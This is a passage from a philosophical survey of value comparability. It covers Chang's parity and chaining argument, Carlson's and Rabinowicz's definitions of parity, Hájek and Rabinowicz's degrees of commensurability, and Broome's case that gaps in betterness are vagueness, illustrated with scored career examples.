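If the appointments committee can truthfully say that Aye and Bea are of a similar standard, the two philosophers compare in some way, even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls this relation parity and argues for it by elimination. She uses the small-improvement argument to rule out the three ordinary relations, the chaining argument to rule out incomparability, and further arguments to rule out vagueness. If all these arguments succeed, only a fourth relation remains.

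### The chaining argument

Chang compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Suppose the small-improvement argument applies to them, so neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Imagine a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly less creative in one respect, then another slightly less creative than that one, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly far more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.

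Chang then works back up the series, in which neighbouring sculptors differ only by a small change in a single respect. Her key premise, the small unidimensional difference principle, is that if two things of very different kinds are comparable, such a change in one of them can't make them incomparable. Since Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, he is also comparable with the slightly better sculptor next in line, and so on up to Michelangelo. But none of the ordinary relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, so some other relation must.

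The argument doesn't require every step down the series to make the sculptor worse overall, because a little less of one quality might improve the whole. It also doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. That assumption would make the argument much shorter, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi. But no incomparabilist would grant it, because two careers can both be better than a dreadful one without being comparable with each other.

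Chang defends the principle mainly by arguing that its denial is hard to believe. She asks how, if incomparable things have no evaluative difference between them, a tiny change to one of two careers could eliminate the evaluative difference between the two.

One answer is that enough small changes of one kind can bring in a value of another kind. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600, which was then the average income of the richest one per cent of American households. Somewhere along the way the lawyer joins the upper class, which might matter to the comparison apart from the salary. The careers would then differ in more than one respect. Chang replies that we can sometimes give the earlier careers a little of the new value too. We can also improve one career in small steps while worsening its rival, so that neither has to change as much. She needs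 only one series without the problem, and the sculptors example seems to provide it.

She accepts a more serious limit on the principle. Suppose that we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that we rank states of affairs by a Pareto rule: one state is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state, and of 9 and 10 in another. By the rule, the states are incomparable. If the first person's well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first. A small change in one respect has turned incomparability into comparability, so the principle fails here. Chang therefore restricts it to cases in which we can balance the relevant respects against each other, as she thinks we do with salary and working conditions.

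The careers scored on pay and interest don't fall clearly on either side of this restriction. We do balance pay against interest, but any weight on pay from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. Suppose we lower the pay score of A, which scores (8, 4), and leave interest at 4. At a pay score of 6.7 the gap with B remains, because at a weight of 0.6 the reduced career is worth 5.62 and B is worth 5.6. At 6.6, B is better at every admissible weight. If only unanimous verdicts count as comparisons, a tenth of a point separates incomparability from comparability. An incomparabilist who reads the example this way is applying a Pareto rule, with weights in place of people, even though the respects can be balanced within limits.

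The sharp cut-off is hard to believe as a fact about real careers. But an incomparabilist doesn't need a sharp one.

### A sorites, or a begged question?

Philosophers call arguments like the one about hairs and baldness sorites arguments. By the same reasoning, if one more pound never makes a person rich, a millionaire isn't rich. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chaining argument probably goes wrong in the same way, with "comparable with Mozart" in place of "rich".

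Chang anticipated the charge. She points out that some arguments of this form are sound, such as the proof that every number we reach by repeatedly adding one to zero is a natural number. A sorites also needs a vague predicate, and "comparable" doesn't seem to come in degrees, although Chang isn't certain that this settles the matter. Her main defence concerns Mozart and Michelangelo. If the three ordinary relations clearly fail to hold between them, their comparability could be unsettled only if comparability included some further relation, so anyone who says it is unsettled has conceded that parity is possible.

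Elson points out that the vagueness might lie elsewhere in the series. Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart, and Talentlessi definitely worse than Mozart, while it is vague whether some sculptors between them are worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. Chang's defence doesn't cover these sculptors, because "worse than Mozart" doesn't clearly fail to apply to them, and no fourth relation is needed to explain why their comparability is unsettled.

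This view also explains why the difference principle is so appealing. The philosopher Crispin Wright argued that vague words tolerate changes too small to affect whether they apply, which is why it seems one more pound could never make anyone rich. If "comparable with Mozart" has a vague boundary, we should expect a similar principle about comparability to seem obvious, whether or not parity exists.

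If the boundary is instead sharp, the difference principle directly contradicts incomparabilism, since the principle implies that no such boundary exists. Chang would have to defend the principle against someone who believes in the boundary, and once she had done so, the series of sculptors would add nothing. Elson doesn't claim to have disproved parity, or even to have proved that the argument is a sorites. We know that the argument about pounds has gone wrong because we know that a millionaire is rich, but nobody in this debate is entitled to assume that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

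Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the principle may beg the question and that it severely limits the room for incomparability. Almost anything becomes clearly worse than a fine example of something else if we make it bad enough. Someone who thinks Michelangelo and Mozart are incomparable must therefore think that comparability with Mozart ends somewhere between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, which the principle rules out. Chang can answer that incomparability survives wherever the relevant respects don't balance. But she thinks they do balance for careers, Raz's own example, so her restriction concedes little to him.

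The chaining argument therefore gives a committed incomparabilist little reason to change their mind. It shows that they must accept a boundary between "worse" and "incomparable", but accepting a vague boundary seems a minor concession unless Broome is right that incomparability and vagueness can't exist together.

### A difference that favours neither side

Even a successful chaining argument would show only that some fourth relation holds, not what that relation is like. Chang's positive account starts from evaluative differences, which *Hard Choices* describes by whether they favour one side and whether they have a size above zero.

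| Relation | Does the difference favour one side? | Is its size above zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |
| Incomparable | There is no difference | There is no difference |

Chang's example compares the tastiness of a bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie. The difference between the sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet, and the difference between the sorbet and itself is zero. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious, but the sorbet is sharp and refreshing while the pie is sweet and comforting. Chang thinks the difference between them favours neither but is not zero.

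Chang explains how parity is possible by arguing that many values have a quality as well as a quantity. One amount can only be more than, less than or equal to another, but it doesn't follow that pleasure, justice or beauty works the same way. Quality and quantity together determine how the desserts compare. A generous slice of pie is better than a thimbleful of sorbet, despite the difference in quality, whereas an ordinary slice of pie and a decent bowl of sorbet are "in the same neighbourhood" of pleasurableness.

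In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang (2016) says that nothing is on a par with itself and that parity is symmetrical, so if A is on a par with B, B is on a par with A. But parity isn't transitive. A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, while A+ is better than A.

The account fits the feeling that some hard choices are closer than others. Chang allows differences that favour neither side to vary in size. So she could say that the careers scoring (6.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 6.5) are on a par with a small difference between them, and that A and B are on a par with a larger one. An incomparabilist could only describe how much improvement would settle each choice.

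It is less clear what these differences are. Chang once compared them to the distance between London and Glasgow, 345 air miles, which favours neither city. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, replies that distance isn't something one city can have more of than another. We can compare how far north they are, but that difference favours Glasgow. If the difference between two items on a par is instead qualitative, Carlson thinks it looks more like a barrier to comparison than a kind of comparison.

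The thimbleful of sorbet gives Chang a partial answer, because it shows that items can be compared even when they differ in quality. But the pie and the sorbet would differ in quality even if they were exactly equally tasty, so this difference can't show that the difference in tastiness is above zero. The small-improvement argument rules out a difference of zero, but we still need the chaining argument to rule out the possibility that there is no difference of any size, not even zero.

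The idea of a neighbourhood can't supply what is missing either. In *Hard Choices*, Chang explains being in the same neighbourhood the same way she explains parity, as having a difference of some size that favours neither side. Elsewhere she uses the phrase more loosely, as when she says that Mozart and Michelangelo are both creative geniuses. Being of the same grade makes it harder to believe that they are incomparable, but she notes that two things of the same grade may also be equally good.

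Parfit encouraged Chang to develop her idea when she was a graduate student, and he held a similar view. He thought two things can be imprecisely equal, so that a slight improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. Chang agrees that comparisons can be imprecise, since one thing may be far better than another without any unit to measure the difference. But she denies that imprecise equality is a kind of equality, because it isn't transitive, as exact equality is. She therefore thinks Parfit should have recognised a fourth relation.

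### What we may prefer

Joshua Gert proposed in 2004 that we understand value comparisons through rational preferences. For a given option, a range of strengths of preference may be rational. One option is better than another when its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose that any strength from 4 to 9 is rational for a philosopher's career and any from 5 to 8 for a lawyer's. These ranges overlap, so a person may rationally care more about either career, and Gert can count the two as on a par.

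Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, accepts the basic idea but argues that ranges can't represent the structure of value comparisons. The scored careers show one way they fail. Let B+ be B with 0.2 added to both scores. A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, but there are gaps between A+ and B and between B+ and A.

For A+ to be better than A, the bottom of A+'s range must lie above the top of A's. For A+ not to be better than B, the bottom of A+'s range must be no higher than the top of B's. So the top of A's range lies below the top of B's. The same reasoning about B+ puts the top of B's range below the top of A's. These can't both be true, so no choice of ranges fits these four careers.

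Rabinowicz replaces the ranges with whole preference orderings. An ordering is permissible unless we ought not to have it. A is better than B when every permissible ordering puts A first, and the two are on a par when some permissible orderings put A first and others put B first. This handles the careers example, because permissible orderings can rank A and B differently while all of them put A+ above A.

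The analysis also yields many more relations than Chang's four. A person may prefer A, prefer B, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. For any pair, at least one of these four responses is permissible, which leaves fifteen possible combinations of permissible responses. We can sort them as follows.

| Relation | What is permissible | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Only preferring A | 1 |
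| B is better | Only preferring B | 1 |
| Equally good | Only indifference | 1 |
| Incomparable | Only having none of these attitudes | 1 |
| On a par | Preferring A and preferring B, with or without the other responses | 4 |
| No familiar name | Any other combination | 7 |

In one of the seven unnamed relations, a person is permitted to prefer A or be indifferent, but not to prefer B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rabinowicz regards the fifteen relations only as logical possibilities, and other considerations may rule some out.

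Parity in this sense covers more cases than Chang's talk of neighbourhoods suggests. If Sartre's pupil could rationally prefer either going to England or staying with his mother, the two courses are on a par, whether or not they are close in value. Incomparability becomes rare, because two options are incomparable only if it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them.

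Chang is sympathetic to the model but notes that it rests on a disputed theory of value, the fitting-attitude analysis, on which being better consists in being what we ought to prefer. Someone who thinks we ought to prefer things because they are better will find this the wrong way round. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that if Chang's argument supports a fourth value relation, a parallel argument supports a fourth preference relation, alongside preferring either option and being indifferent. Rabinowicz's list of attitudes would then be incomplete, just as trichotomy is supposed to be.

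### Parity from "better than" alone

Carlson's own definition of parity uses only facts about which items are better than which, not preferences. C counts as almost better than B if C isn't better than B, but either everything better than C is better than B, or C is better than everything that B is better than. A and B are on a par when neither is better than the other and some third item is better than one of them and almost better than the other. A mirror-image clause covers third items that are worse.

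Adding 0.8 to both of A's scores gives such an item, a career C that scores (8.8, 4.8). C beats A at every weight. It beats B at every admissible weight except the lowest, 0.4, where they tie. Any career that beats C at every admissible weight therefore also beats B at every admissible weight. So C falls just short of beating B, and A and B are on a par by Carlson's definition.

This definition makes parity precise, but an incomparabilist already accepts every fact it uses. The careers are ordered exactly as they were in the example of incomparability. To count A and B as comparable, we need a reason to think that any pair meeting the definition is comparable. Carlson takes this reason from a strengthened version of the chaining argument. A career very slightly better than C is better than B, and so comparable with it. If the small step down to C can't destroy comparability, C is comparable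 with B too, and the same reasoning applies to the further small steps from C to A.

Carlson recognises that a committed trichotomist will refuse the step down to C. He adds that improving C in any respect makes it better than B, which makes it more plausible that C and B are already comparable. Still, he accepts that without the chaining argument he has no obvious way to show that pairs meeting his definition are comparable. Like Chang, he also has to assume that there is no fifth basic relation.

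### Degrees of agreement

Knowing that permissible orderings disagree about A and B doesn't tell us how much they disagree. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, therefore measure the proportion that favours each side. If nearly all permissible orderings put one option first, they call it "almost better" than the other. (Carlson uses the same phrase for his auxiliary relation, in a different sense.)

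In their account, each admissible weighting of the criteria gives a permissible ordering, so the career example needs no changes. If we measure weights by their share of the range from 0.4 to 0.6, successive improvements to A have the following effect.

| Career compared with B | Weights at which it beats B | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| A, scoring (8, 4) | Above 0.5 | 50% |
| A+, scoring (8.2, 4.2) | Above 0.475 | 62.5% |
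| A with 0.6 added to both scores | Above 0.425 | 87.5% |
| C, or A with 0.8 added | Above 0.4 | 100%, apart from a tie at 0.4 |
| A with 1 added | All | 100% |

Only the last career is better than B. C shows that a share of 100 per cent isn't always enough when there are infinitely many weights, because a single weight takes up none of the range but can still keep the orderings from being unanimous. The career with 0.6 added is almost better than B if we set the threshold at, say, 85 per cent. A person might well prefer it with only slight hesitation, and calling the two "on a par" would hide how different this choice is from the one between A and B.

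Like the shares of the three strict completions, these percentages change if we measure the weights differently. Hájek and Rabinowicz treat the measure as primitive, and we choose it to fit the value judgements we already make. A degree of agreement therefore can't be independent evidence for those judgements.

We also cannot safely complete an ordering by filling each gap in favour of the side that most permissible orderings support. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine four groups of people who spend their lives listening to Bach, Strauss, the saxophonist Kenny G and the local army band. Each group is much larger than the one before but hears worse music. More listeners can make up for slightly worse music, but no number of them can make up for the drop from music to muzak. Reasonable people disagree about where that drop comes.

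| Last one to count as music | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Kenny G | Kenny G, Strauss, Bach, army band |
| Strauss | Strauss, Bach, army band, Kenny G |
| Bach | Bach, army band, Kenny G, Strauss |

Two of the three orderings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G, yet all three put Bach above the army band. Following the majority on each pair therefore leads in a circle and doesn't produce a completion. With more groups, we can make each majority as large as we like, short of unanimity, and still get a circle. The career example doesn't have this problem because it has only one weight, and no comparison changes direction more than once as that weight rises. The majority verdicts then agree with the ranking at the middle weight.

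The music example also contains a gap that no improvement in one respect can close. However many people listen to Strauss, someone who counts only Bach as music will still rank the Bach group higher. *Persistent Value Relations* (Andersson and Garcia, 2025) places persistent forms of parity in a wider family that includes persistent forms of betterness and equality.

Hájek and Rabinowicz developed their model for a problem in population ethics. A series of apparent improvements, each with more people and slightly lower quality of life, seems to lead from a population with excellent lives to a vast one whose lives are barely worth living. If some steps are only almost improvements, the last population can be worse than the first. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, accept that the model adds structure missing from Parfit's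 imprecise equality, but argue that it avoids the unwelcome conclusion that the last population is better only with serious drawbacks.

### A new relation, or the old ones rearranged?

Carlson defines parity from "better than", but parity can still be a new relation. We can define "equally good" in a similar way, as the relation between things that are better than, and worse than, exactly the same things, and we still count equality as a genuine comparison. Rabinowicz defines both parity and betterness by what we may prefer, so the two have the same standing in his analysis. Chang reads both accounts as describing parity without reducing it to the ordinary relations, though she is unsure whether Carlson and Rabinowicz intend this.

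The models show that a fourth relation is coherent, but not that it is a form of comparison, because the other readings can use the same mathematics. An incomparabilist can count only unanimous verdicts as comparisons, and a defender of vagueness can treat each admissible weight as a sharpening. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that their permissible orderings could equally represent ways of making a vague ordering precise, with "almost better" becoming "almost definitely better". They prefer their own interpretation mainly because they accept the fitting-attitude analysis, and they don't claim to have refuted the alternative. In *How It All Relates*, Andersson (2017) rejects the extra relation and argues that we have no reason to think things can't stand in one of the three familiar relations.

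Raz allows us to act on either of two undefeated sets of reasons, and Rabinowicz allows us to prefer either of two options on a par. For the choice between law and the clarinet, they could agree about everything a person may prefer or do, and differ only over whether to call the careers comparable. Chang disagrees with Raz about more than terminology, because she thinks that only a positive relation can justify a choice. Her case for parity therefore depends more on that claim and the chaining argument than on any of the models.

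Rabinowicz's version does distinguish between a completion as a set of claims about value and a completion as a set of preferences. The claim that A is better than B is false, because not every permissible ordering puts A first, but a preference for A over B may be permissible, as it is for someone who gives pay a weight of 0.55. However, the completion that ranked A above B and B− above A− matches no admissible weight, so nobody may adopt it even as a set of preferences if admissible weights are the only source of permissible orderings.

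## Vagueness: Broome's case that one ordinary relation holds but it is unsettled which

Broome argues in his 2022 chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, in Andersson and Herlitz's volume, that all gaps in betterness are due to vagueness. On his view, when two careers, A and B, form a gap, we can't truly say that A is better than B, but we can't truly deny it either, because "better" is vague and A and B are a borderline case. Broome therefore thinks Raz and Chang go too far when they say that neither career is better and that the two are not equally good.

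### Two borderlines

Broome holds one item fixed and compares it with a smoothly changing series of others. He starts with redness, since the structure of a gap needn't have anything to do with value. He compares a reddish orange with a series of colours that runs from pure red at the top to bluish purple at the bottom. Colours near the top are definitely redder than the orange, and the orange is definitely redder than colours near the bottom. We hesitate to say whether the colours in between are redder than the orange.

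The series contains two regions of borderline cases, one where it is unsettled whether the colours are redder than the orange and one where it is unsettled whether the orange is redder than the colours. Broome distinguishes three ways the regions could be arranged.

| Arrangement | Where the two regions lie | What is true of a colour in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | They coincide | Unsettled whether it is redder than the orange, and unsettled whether the orange is redder |
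| Overlapping | The region for "redder than the orange" lies higher, but they share some colours | The same |
| Non-overlapping | The region for "redder than the orange" lies higher, and they share no colours | Definitely not redder than the orange, and the orange is definitely not redder |

In the non-overlapping arrangement, no colour in the middle is equal in redness to the orange either. If one were, every colour above it would be redder than the orange, and there would be no stretch of colours for which both comparisons fail. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness, meaning it is definite that neither item is redder and that they are not equally red, whereas soft incommensurateness is vagueness.

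Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity both count as hard, so a good argument against hard incommensurateness would count against both.

We can treat the careers scored on pay and interest the same way. If we hold B fixed and raise or lower both of A's scores by the same amount, less than 0.8, the new career beats B at some weights and loses at others. The two borderline regions therefore match, except perhaps at their ends.

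### What is definitely true of a gap

On the vagueness reading, each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is one sharpening of "better career". Each weight gives every career a single number, so it ranks them completely.

It follows that trichotomy, the claim that "A is better, or B is better, or they are equally good", is true on every sharpening and so definitely true, although none of its three parts is definitely true. In this sense, an ordinary relation holds between A and B, but it is unsettled which. Choosing a single weight would make "better" precise and so complete the ordering.

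The result depends on every sharpening being complete. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, could not rule out on logical grounds that some sharpenings of a vague comparative have gaps. He argued only that they can't all have them, at least when the two borderline regions match. If every sharpening left a stretch of careers neither better nor worse than B, then on each one the careers worse than B would end below the point where the better ones begin. Careers at the top of the unsettled region would lie above that lower point on every sharpening, so they would definitely not be worse than B. But when the regions match, it is unsettled whether those careers are worse.

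A critic could therefore count "ahead at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6" as one more meaning of "better", alongside those given by the individual weights. None of the three relations holds between A and B on that meaning, so it would no longer be definitely true that one of them does.

### The collapsing principle

In 1997 Broome gave a quick argument against hard incommensurateness, which he then called hard indeterminacy. The argument relies on his collapsing principle. Applied to "better", the principle is that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Broome meant it to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "heavier".

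His reason was that the slightest asymmetry is enough to make one thing better than another, just as the slightest tilt of the scales shows that one object is heavier. He gave the example of Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose you must name the next one after either Exe or Wye, whoever was greater. You find it false that Wye was greater, but not false that Exe was. You needn't hesitate or toss a coin, because you should obviously name the suburb after Exe. Broome thought this could be obvious only if Exe was the greater Australian.

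Suppose the series of colours has a hard stretch in the middle, and the upper edge of that stretch is vague. Take a colour on that edge.

1. It is false that the orange is redder than this colour, because that is false throughout the hard stretch and everywhere above it.
2. It is not false that the colour is redder than the orange, because on the edge this is unsettled.
3. By the collapsing principle, the colour is redder than the orange, so it is not on a vague edge after all.

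The same goes for every other colour on this edge and for those on the lower edge, so any hard stretch must have perfectly sharp edges. Broome found this implausible because nobody could detect the exact point where colours stopped being redder than the orange, and he did not believe that redness has undetectable boundaries. (Epistemicists do believe in such boundaries, so this step would not persuade them.) The reasoning also rules out overlapping borderlines, which leaves only matching ones.

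The principle has an awkward consequence for Broome's own view. Near the top of the unsettled region, it seems nearly true that a colour is redder than the orange and nearly false that the orange is redder. But Broome also proposed a more general form of the principle, on which a comparison is true if it is more true than its reverse. The nearly true comparison would then be true, so as the colours get less red, the comparison must drop suddenly from true to not even nearly true. Broome called this paradoxical but accepted it as less bad than a hard stretch, which would require a sudden drop from true to false.

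### Countries, cavaliers and philosophers

Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014) offers a counterexample based on his taste in holidays. He prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, but size makes no further difference to him. He has no reason to prefer Russia to the United States, for instance, just because it is far bigger. China is clearly large, Ireland clearly isn't, and France is a borderline case. Suppose the three are equally good destinations in every other way. There are then two kinds of sharpening.

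| Sharpening of "large" | France and Ireland | China and France |
|---|---|---|
| France counts as large | France is better | Equally good |
| France does not count as large | Equally good | China is better |

It is false that Ireland is better than France, because Ireland isn't better on either kind of sharpening. But it is not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large. So applying the principle to an ordinary borderline case leads to a contradiction.

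In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) doubts that the contradiction follows. A defender of the principle could allow France to be better than Ireland merely because France is borderline large and Ireland isn't large at all. Broome replies on Elson's behalf that France isn't large under some sharpening of "large". Under that sharpening, France and Ireland are equally good, so France can't be definitely better.

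Gustafsson nevertheless rejects the principle. He imagines two prospective cavaliers who are alike except that one has a full head of hair and the other is borderline bald, and supposes that baldness makes a cavalier worse. The borderline bald man is clearly not the better cavalier, but it is unsettled whether the other man is better or the two are equally good.

Carlson had published the first counterexamples in 2004. In one, two philosophers, Alf and Beth, are equally good in every way that clearly matters, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. If it is unsettled whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, it is unsettled whether Alf is better, though Beth certainly isn't. Broome answered that Carlson had assumed a property's relevance can be unsettled, which the collapsing principle rules out. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu 2011) took Broome's side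 against Raz, and Elson reports that Constantinescu proposed limiting the principle to cases where the relevance of each property is settled. Neither defence works for the countries or the cavaliers, because size and baldness clearly matter there and it is unsettled only who or what has them. Garcia and Werkmäster (2024) observe that objections to the principle have often used borderline cases of one of these two kinds.

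Our careers also provide a counterexample. C, which scores (8.8, 4.8), beats B at every admissible weight except 0.4, where they tie. It is therefore definitely false that B is better than C, and not definitely false that C is better than B, yet it is not definitely true that C is better. This counterexample disappears if we exclude the endpoints of the range of weights, so it is less damaging than Elson's.

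These cases also suggest what is wrong with the Canberra story. Anyone booking a holiday for Elson should choose France over Ireland, even though the two may be equally good, because France is better on some ways of drawing the line and no worse on any. Likewise, Exe can be the obvious choice without definitely being the greater Australian.

In 2022 Broome accepted Elson's counterexample and stopped claiming that the principle is always true. He still thinks it may hold in common cases, since Elson's example depends on an unusual standard that sorts every destination into two grades. He also notes that the example contains no hard incommensurateness, because any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely equally good.

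### A weaker principle

Carlson, in *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013), and Herlitz and Andersson, in *A more plausible collapsing principle* (2018), considered a version that survives Elson's example. On this version, if y is definitely not better than x, but it is not definite that x is not better than y, then x is definitely at least as good as y. This holds in both cases, since France is definitely at least as good as Ireland, and C is definitely at least as good as B.

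The weaker principle still excludes a hard stretch with vague edges. The colour on the upper edge would have to be definitely either redder than the orange or equally red. On any sharpening that puts it inside the hard stretch, it isn't redder, so it must be equally red. But then the orange would be redder than every colour further down, including those in the rest of the hard stretch, and it is definitely not redder than those.

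This would be a powerful argument if we had a reason to accept the weaker principle. An incomparabilist thinks a colour on the edge is redder than the orange on some sharpenings and incomparable with it on others. The principle requires the two to be equally red on those other sharpenings, so it assumes what the incomparabilist denies. Broome sees no independent attraction in it and doesn't use it.

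Andersson defended the original principle in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015), but concluded that the debate seems to reach a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for the principle. Rabinowicz had already questioned whether vagueness rules out other kinds of gap. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009), he added vagueness to his model of permissible preferences, which then contained both vagueness and other gaps. Whether vagueness and hard incommensurateness can coexist therefore remains open, and Broome now relies mainly on other considerations.

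### Gradation

Gaps seem to have a graded structure. Each colour in the series is redder than the one before, and each also seems to come closer to being redder than the orange, even where that comparison is unsettled.

Broome explains this with a principle he calls greatervaluation. One thing has a property to a greater degree than another if it has the property on every sharpening on which the other does, and on some further sharpenings. A+ has the property "better than B" at every weight at which A does, and at some others, so A+ is, in Broome's deliberately odd phrase, "more better than" B.

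Greatervaluation compares sets of sharpenings only when one contains the other, so it can't rank "A+ is better than B" against "B is better than A+", which are true on entirely different sharpenings. This let Broome, in 1997, combine degrees of truth with the collapsing principle. If we instead measured a statement's truth by the share of weights on which it is true, "A+ is better than B" would be truer, and the general form of the principle would make A+ definitely better.

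In 1997 Broome thought greatervaluation was sufficient but not necessary for one statement to be truer than another. It isn't necessary because a reddish orange is redder than a pure orange, although neither is red on any sharpening. By 2022 Andersson and Chang had convinced him that it isn't always sufficient either. Many properties come in degrees for reasons unrelated to vagueness, and these degrees can override those from greatervaluation. He now uses greatervaluation only to show how vagueness can produce gradation.

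Hard incommensurateness seems to interrupt the gradation. Every colour in a hard stretch is definitely not redder than the orange, and none is closer than the others to being redder than the orange. Broome concedes that a defender of hard incommensurateness could supply degrees in some other way, but thinks this would take more assumptions and theory.

Incomparability and parity may both be able to account for gradation. An incomparabilist can point out that A+ needs just over 0.6 more on both scores to overtake B, while A needs just over 0.8. Rabinowicz's account of parity does even better. Any permissible ordering that puts A above B also puts A+ above B, and some put only A+ above B, so Broome's comparison between sets of sharpenings works equally well for sets of permissible orderings. Gradation is therefore some evidence against a version of incomparability with no degrees, but hardly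 any against Rabinowicz's parity.

### Where does the student go wrong?

Broome's other consideration is a puzzle about what we ought to do, adapted from the case of Sartre's student. Broome assumes that goodness settles what the student ought to do, once we count everything of value, including national honour and filial duty. With only two options, the student ought to choose one if and only if it is better than the other. He may therefore choose an option unless the other is better.

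One day the student can stay with his mother or travel to Britain by a reasonably safe route, and he stays. By the next day that route has closed and only a more dangerous one is open, but this time he leaves. Both routes form a gap with staying, so he never seems to choose a worse option over a better one. Yet he ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one, which is definitely better. Did he do something wrong, and if so, when?

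If the gaps are hard, staying is definitely not worse than the safe route, and the dangerous route is definitely not worse than staying. Both choices are therefore definitely permissible. Broome considers three ways to solve the puzzle on this assumption.

The first is Broome's earlier view, that the student does nothing wrong but has some protection against the bad outcome. By choosing to stay, the student forms an intention to look after his mother, and intentions tend to persist. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But the student may think again and rationally change his mind, so the protection is weak.

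Another solution draws on Chang's theory of commitment. If the student commits himself to his mother on the first day, he gives himself a new reason to stay, which may make staying better than either route. Leaving on the second day would then be a mistake. Broome replies that the student may still face a gap after we take all his commitments into account. Chang also allows people to drift into a choice without committing to anything.

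Rabinowicz would look for the mistake in the student's preferences. The student seems to prefer staying to the safe route, the safe route to the dangerous one, and the dangerous one to staying. Rabinowicz holds that such circular preferences are never permissible. The usual reason is that they can leave a person with something worse than they could have had, but that is the outcome we wanted to explain. Rabinowicz also argues that preferring one thing to another means favouring it more strongly, which makes circular preferences impossible at any one time. If so, the student must have changed his preferences overnight, and Broome sees nothing generally impermissible in changing one's mind after reflection.

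Vagueness gives a different answer. The careers produce the same pattern if someone chooses B over A+ and later swaps B for A. For each weight, we can check whether these choices are wrong.

| Weight on pay | Choosing B over A+ | Choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.475 | Permissible | Wrong |
| Between 0.475 and 0.5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Wrong | Permissible |

At every weight, at least one of the choices is wrong. So the person definitely makes a wrong choice, although neither choice is definitely wrong. Broome likewise concludes that the student definitely does something impermissible, but that there is usually no answer to which choice it was.

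The solution requires complete sharpenings. On a complete sharpening, if B is not worse than A+ at some weight, it is at least as good as A+, and so better than A. On a sharpening with gaps, B might be neither worse than A+ nor better than A.

Vagueness also makes permissibility a matter of degree. Staying beats the dangerous route on more sharpenings than it beats the safe one, so the student should be more inclined to stay on the second day. If the safe route was almost definitely better than staying, most of the wrong may lie in the first choice.

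We might expect the student to be forbidden to leave once he has turned down the safe route, since leaving would guarantee that he has done something wrong. Broome discusses an unpublished argument by Elson for this conclusion. Elson claims that the student ought not to make both choices and concludes that, since he can no longer undo the first, he ought not to make the second.

Broome answers with a variation in which both routes are definitely better than staying. If the student has foolishly turned down the safe route, he plainly ought to take the dangerous one, even though he ought not to have made both choices. An obligation that held before the first choice may no longer hold after it. Broome thinks the original student may likewise regret staying and reasonably take the dangerous route to reverse his decision, despite the added danger.

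So Broome can condemn the student's pair of choices without saying that he should refuse the dangerous route. An incomparabilist can also call the outcome bad and avoidable, and still hold that each choice was permissible. Broome has the advantage only if such an outcome must involve a wrong choice, a natural assumption that a believer in hard incommensurateness has a reason to reject.

### Elson's burden of proof

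Elson rejects the collapsing principle but agrees with Broome's conclusion. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017), he argues that we already have to believe in vague values, and that these would produce gaps much like the ones we find. Anyone who also believes in incomparability or parity must therefore explain why we need it.

To show that value words are vague, Elson imagines three people who each give £5 a month to charity. King is rich, Pauper isn't, and Merchant is borderline rich. Suppose that giving so little is stingy for a rich person but not for a poor one, so King is stingy and Pauper isn't. If Merchant were clearly stingy or clearly not stingy, it would be unsettled whether this rule held in Merchant's case. To keep the rule, we have to say that Merchant is borderline stingy.

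Vagueness can enter a comparison in two ways. Sometimes the category is vague. Suppose country A has 20,000 more men aged 57 than country B, and B has 10,000 more men aged 50 than A. If men of 57 are borderline cases of military age, it is unsettled which country has more men of military age. More often, the exchange rate between two criteria is vague, like the weight on pay in our example. Elson uses a similar model to compare a costly trip to see polar bears in Manitoba with a cheaper beach holiday in Florida. Adventure and price both matter, but there is no precise rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other.

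Vague exchange rates between values explain why gaps usually occur when each option is better in some respect. They also explain why many such comparisons are still easy, since one option can be better overall at every admissible rate, and why such options are rarely exactly equal in value, since they would have to tie at every admissible rate.

Raz distinguished vagueness from what he considered the main source of incomparability, an incomplete definition of how much each criterion contributes to value. Elson replies that such a definition is naturally understood as a vague exchange rate between the criteria. He accepts that a precise standard could also be incomplete, as when we rank athletes across several races by their finishing positions alone, with no points to combine the results. But he doubts that we evaluate anything this way, because such a standard would leave a gap whenever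 two athletes had each beaten the other in some race, whereas we settle many mixed comparisons easily.

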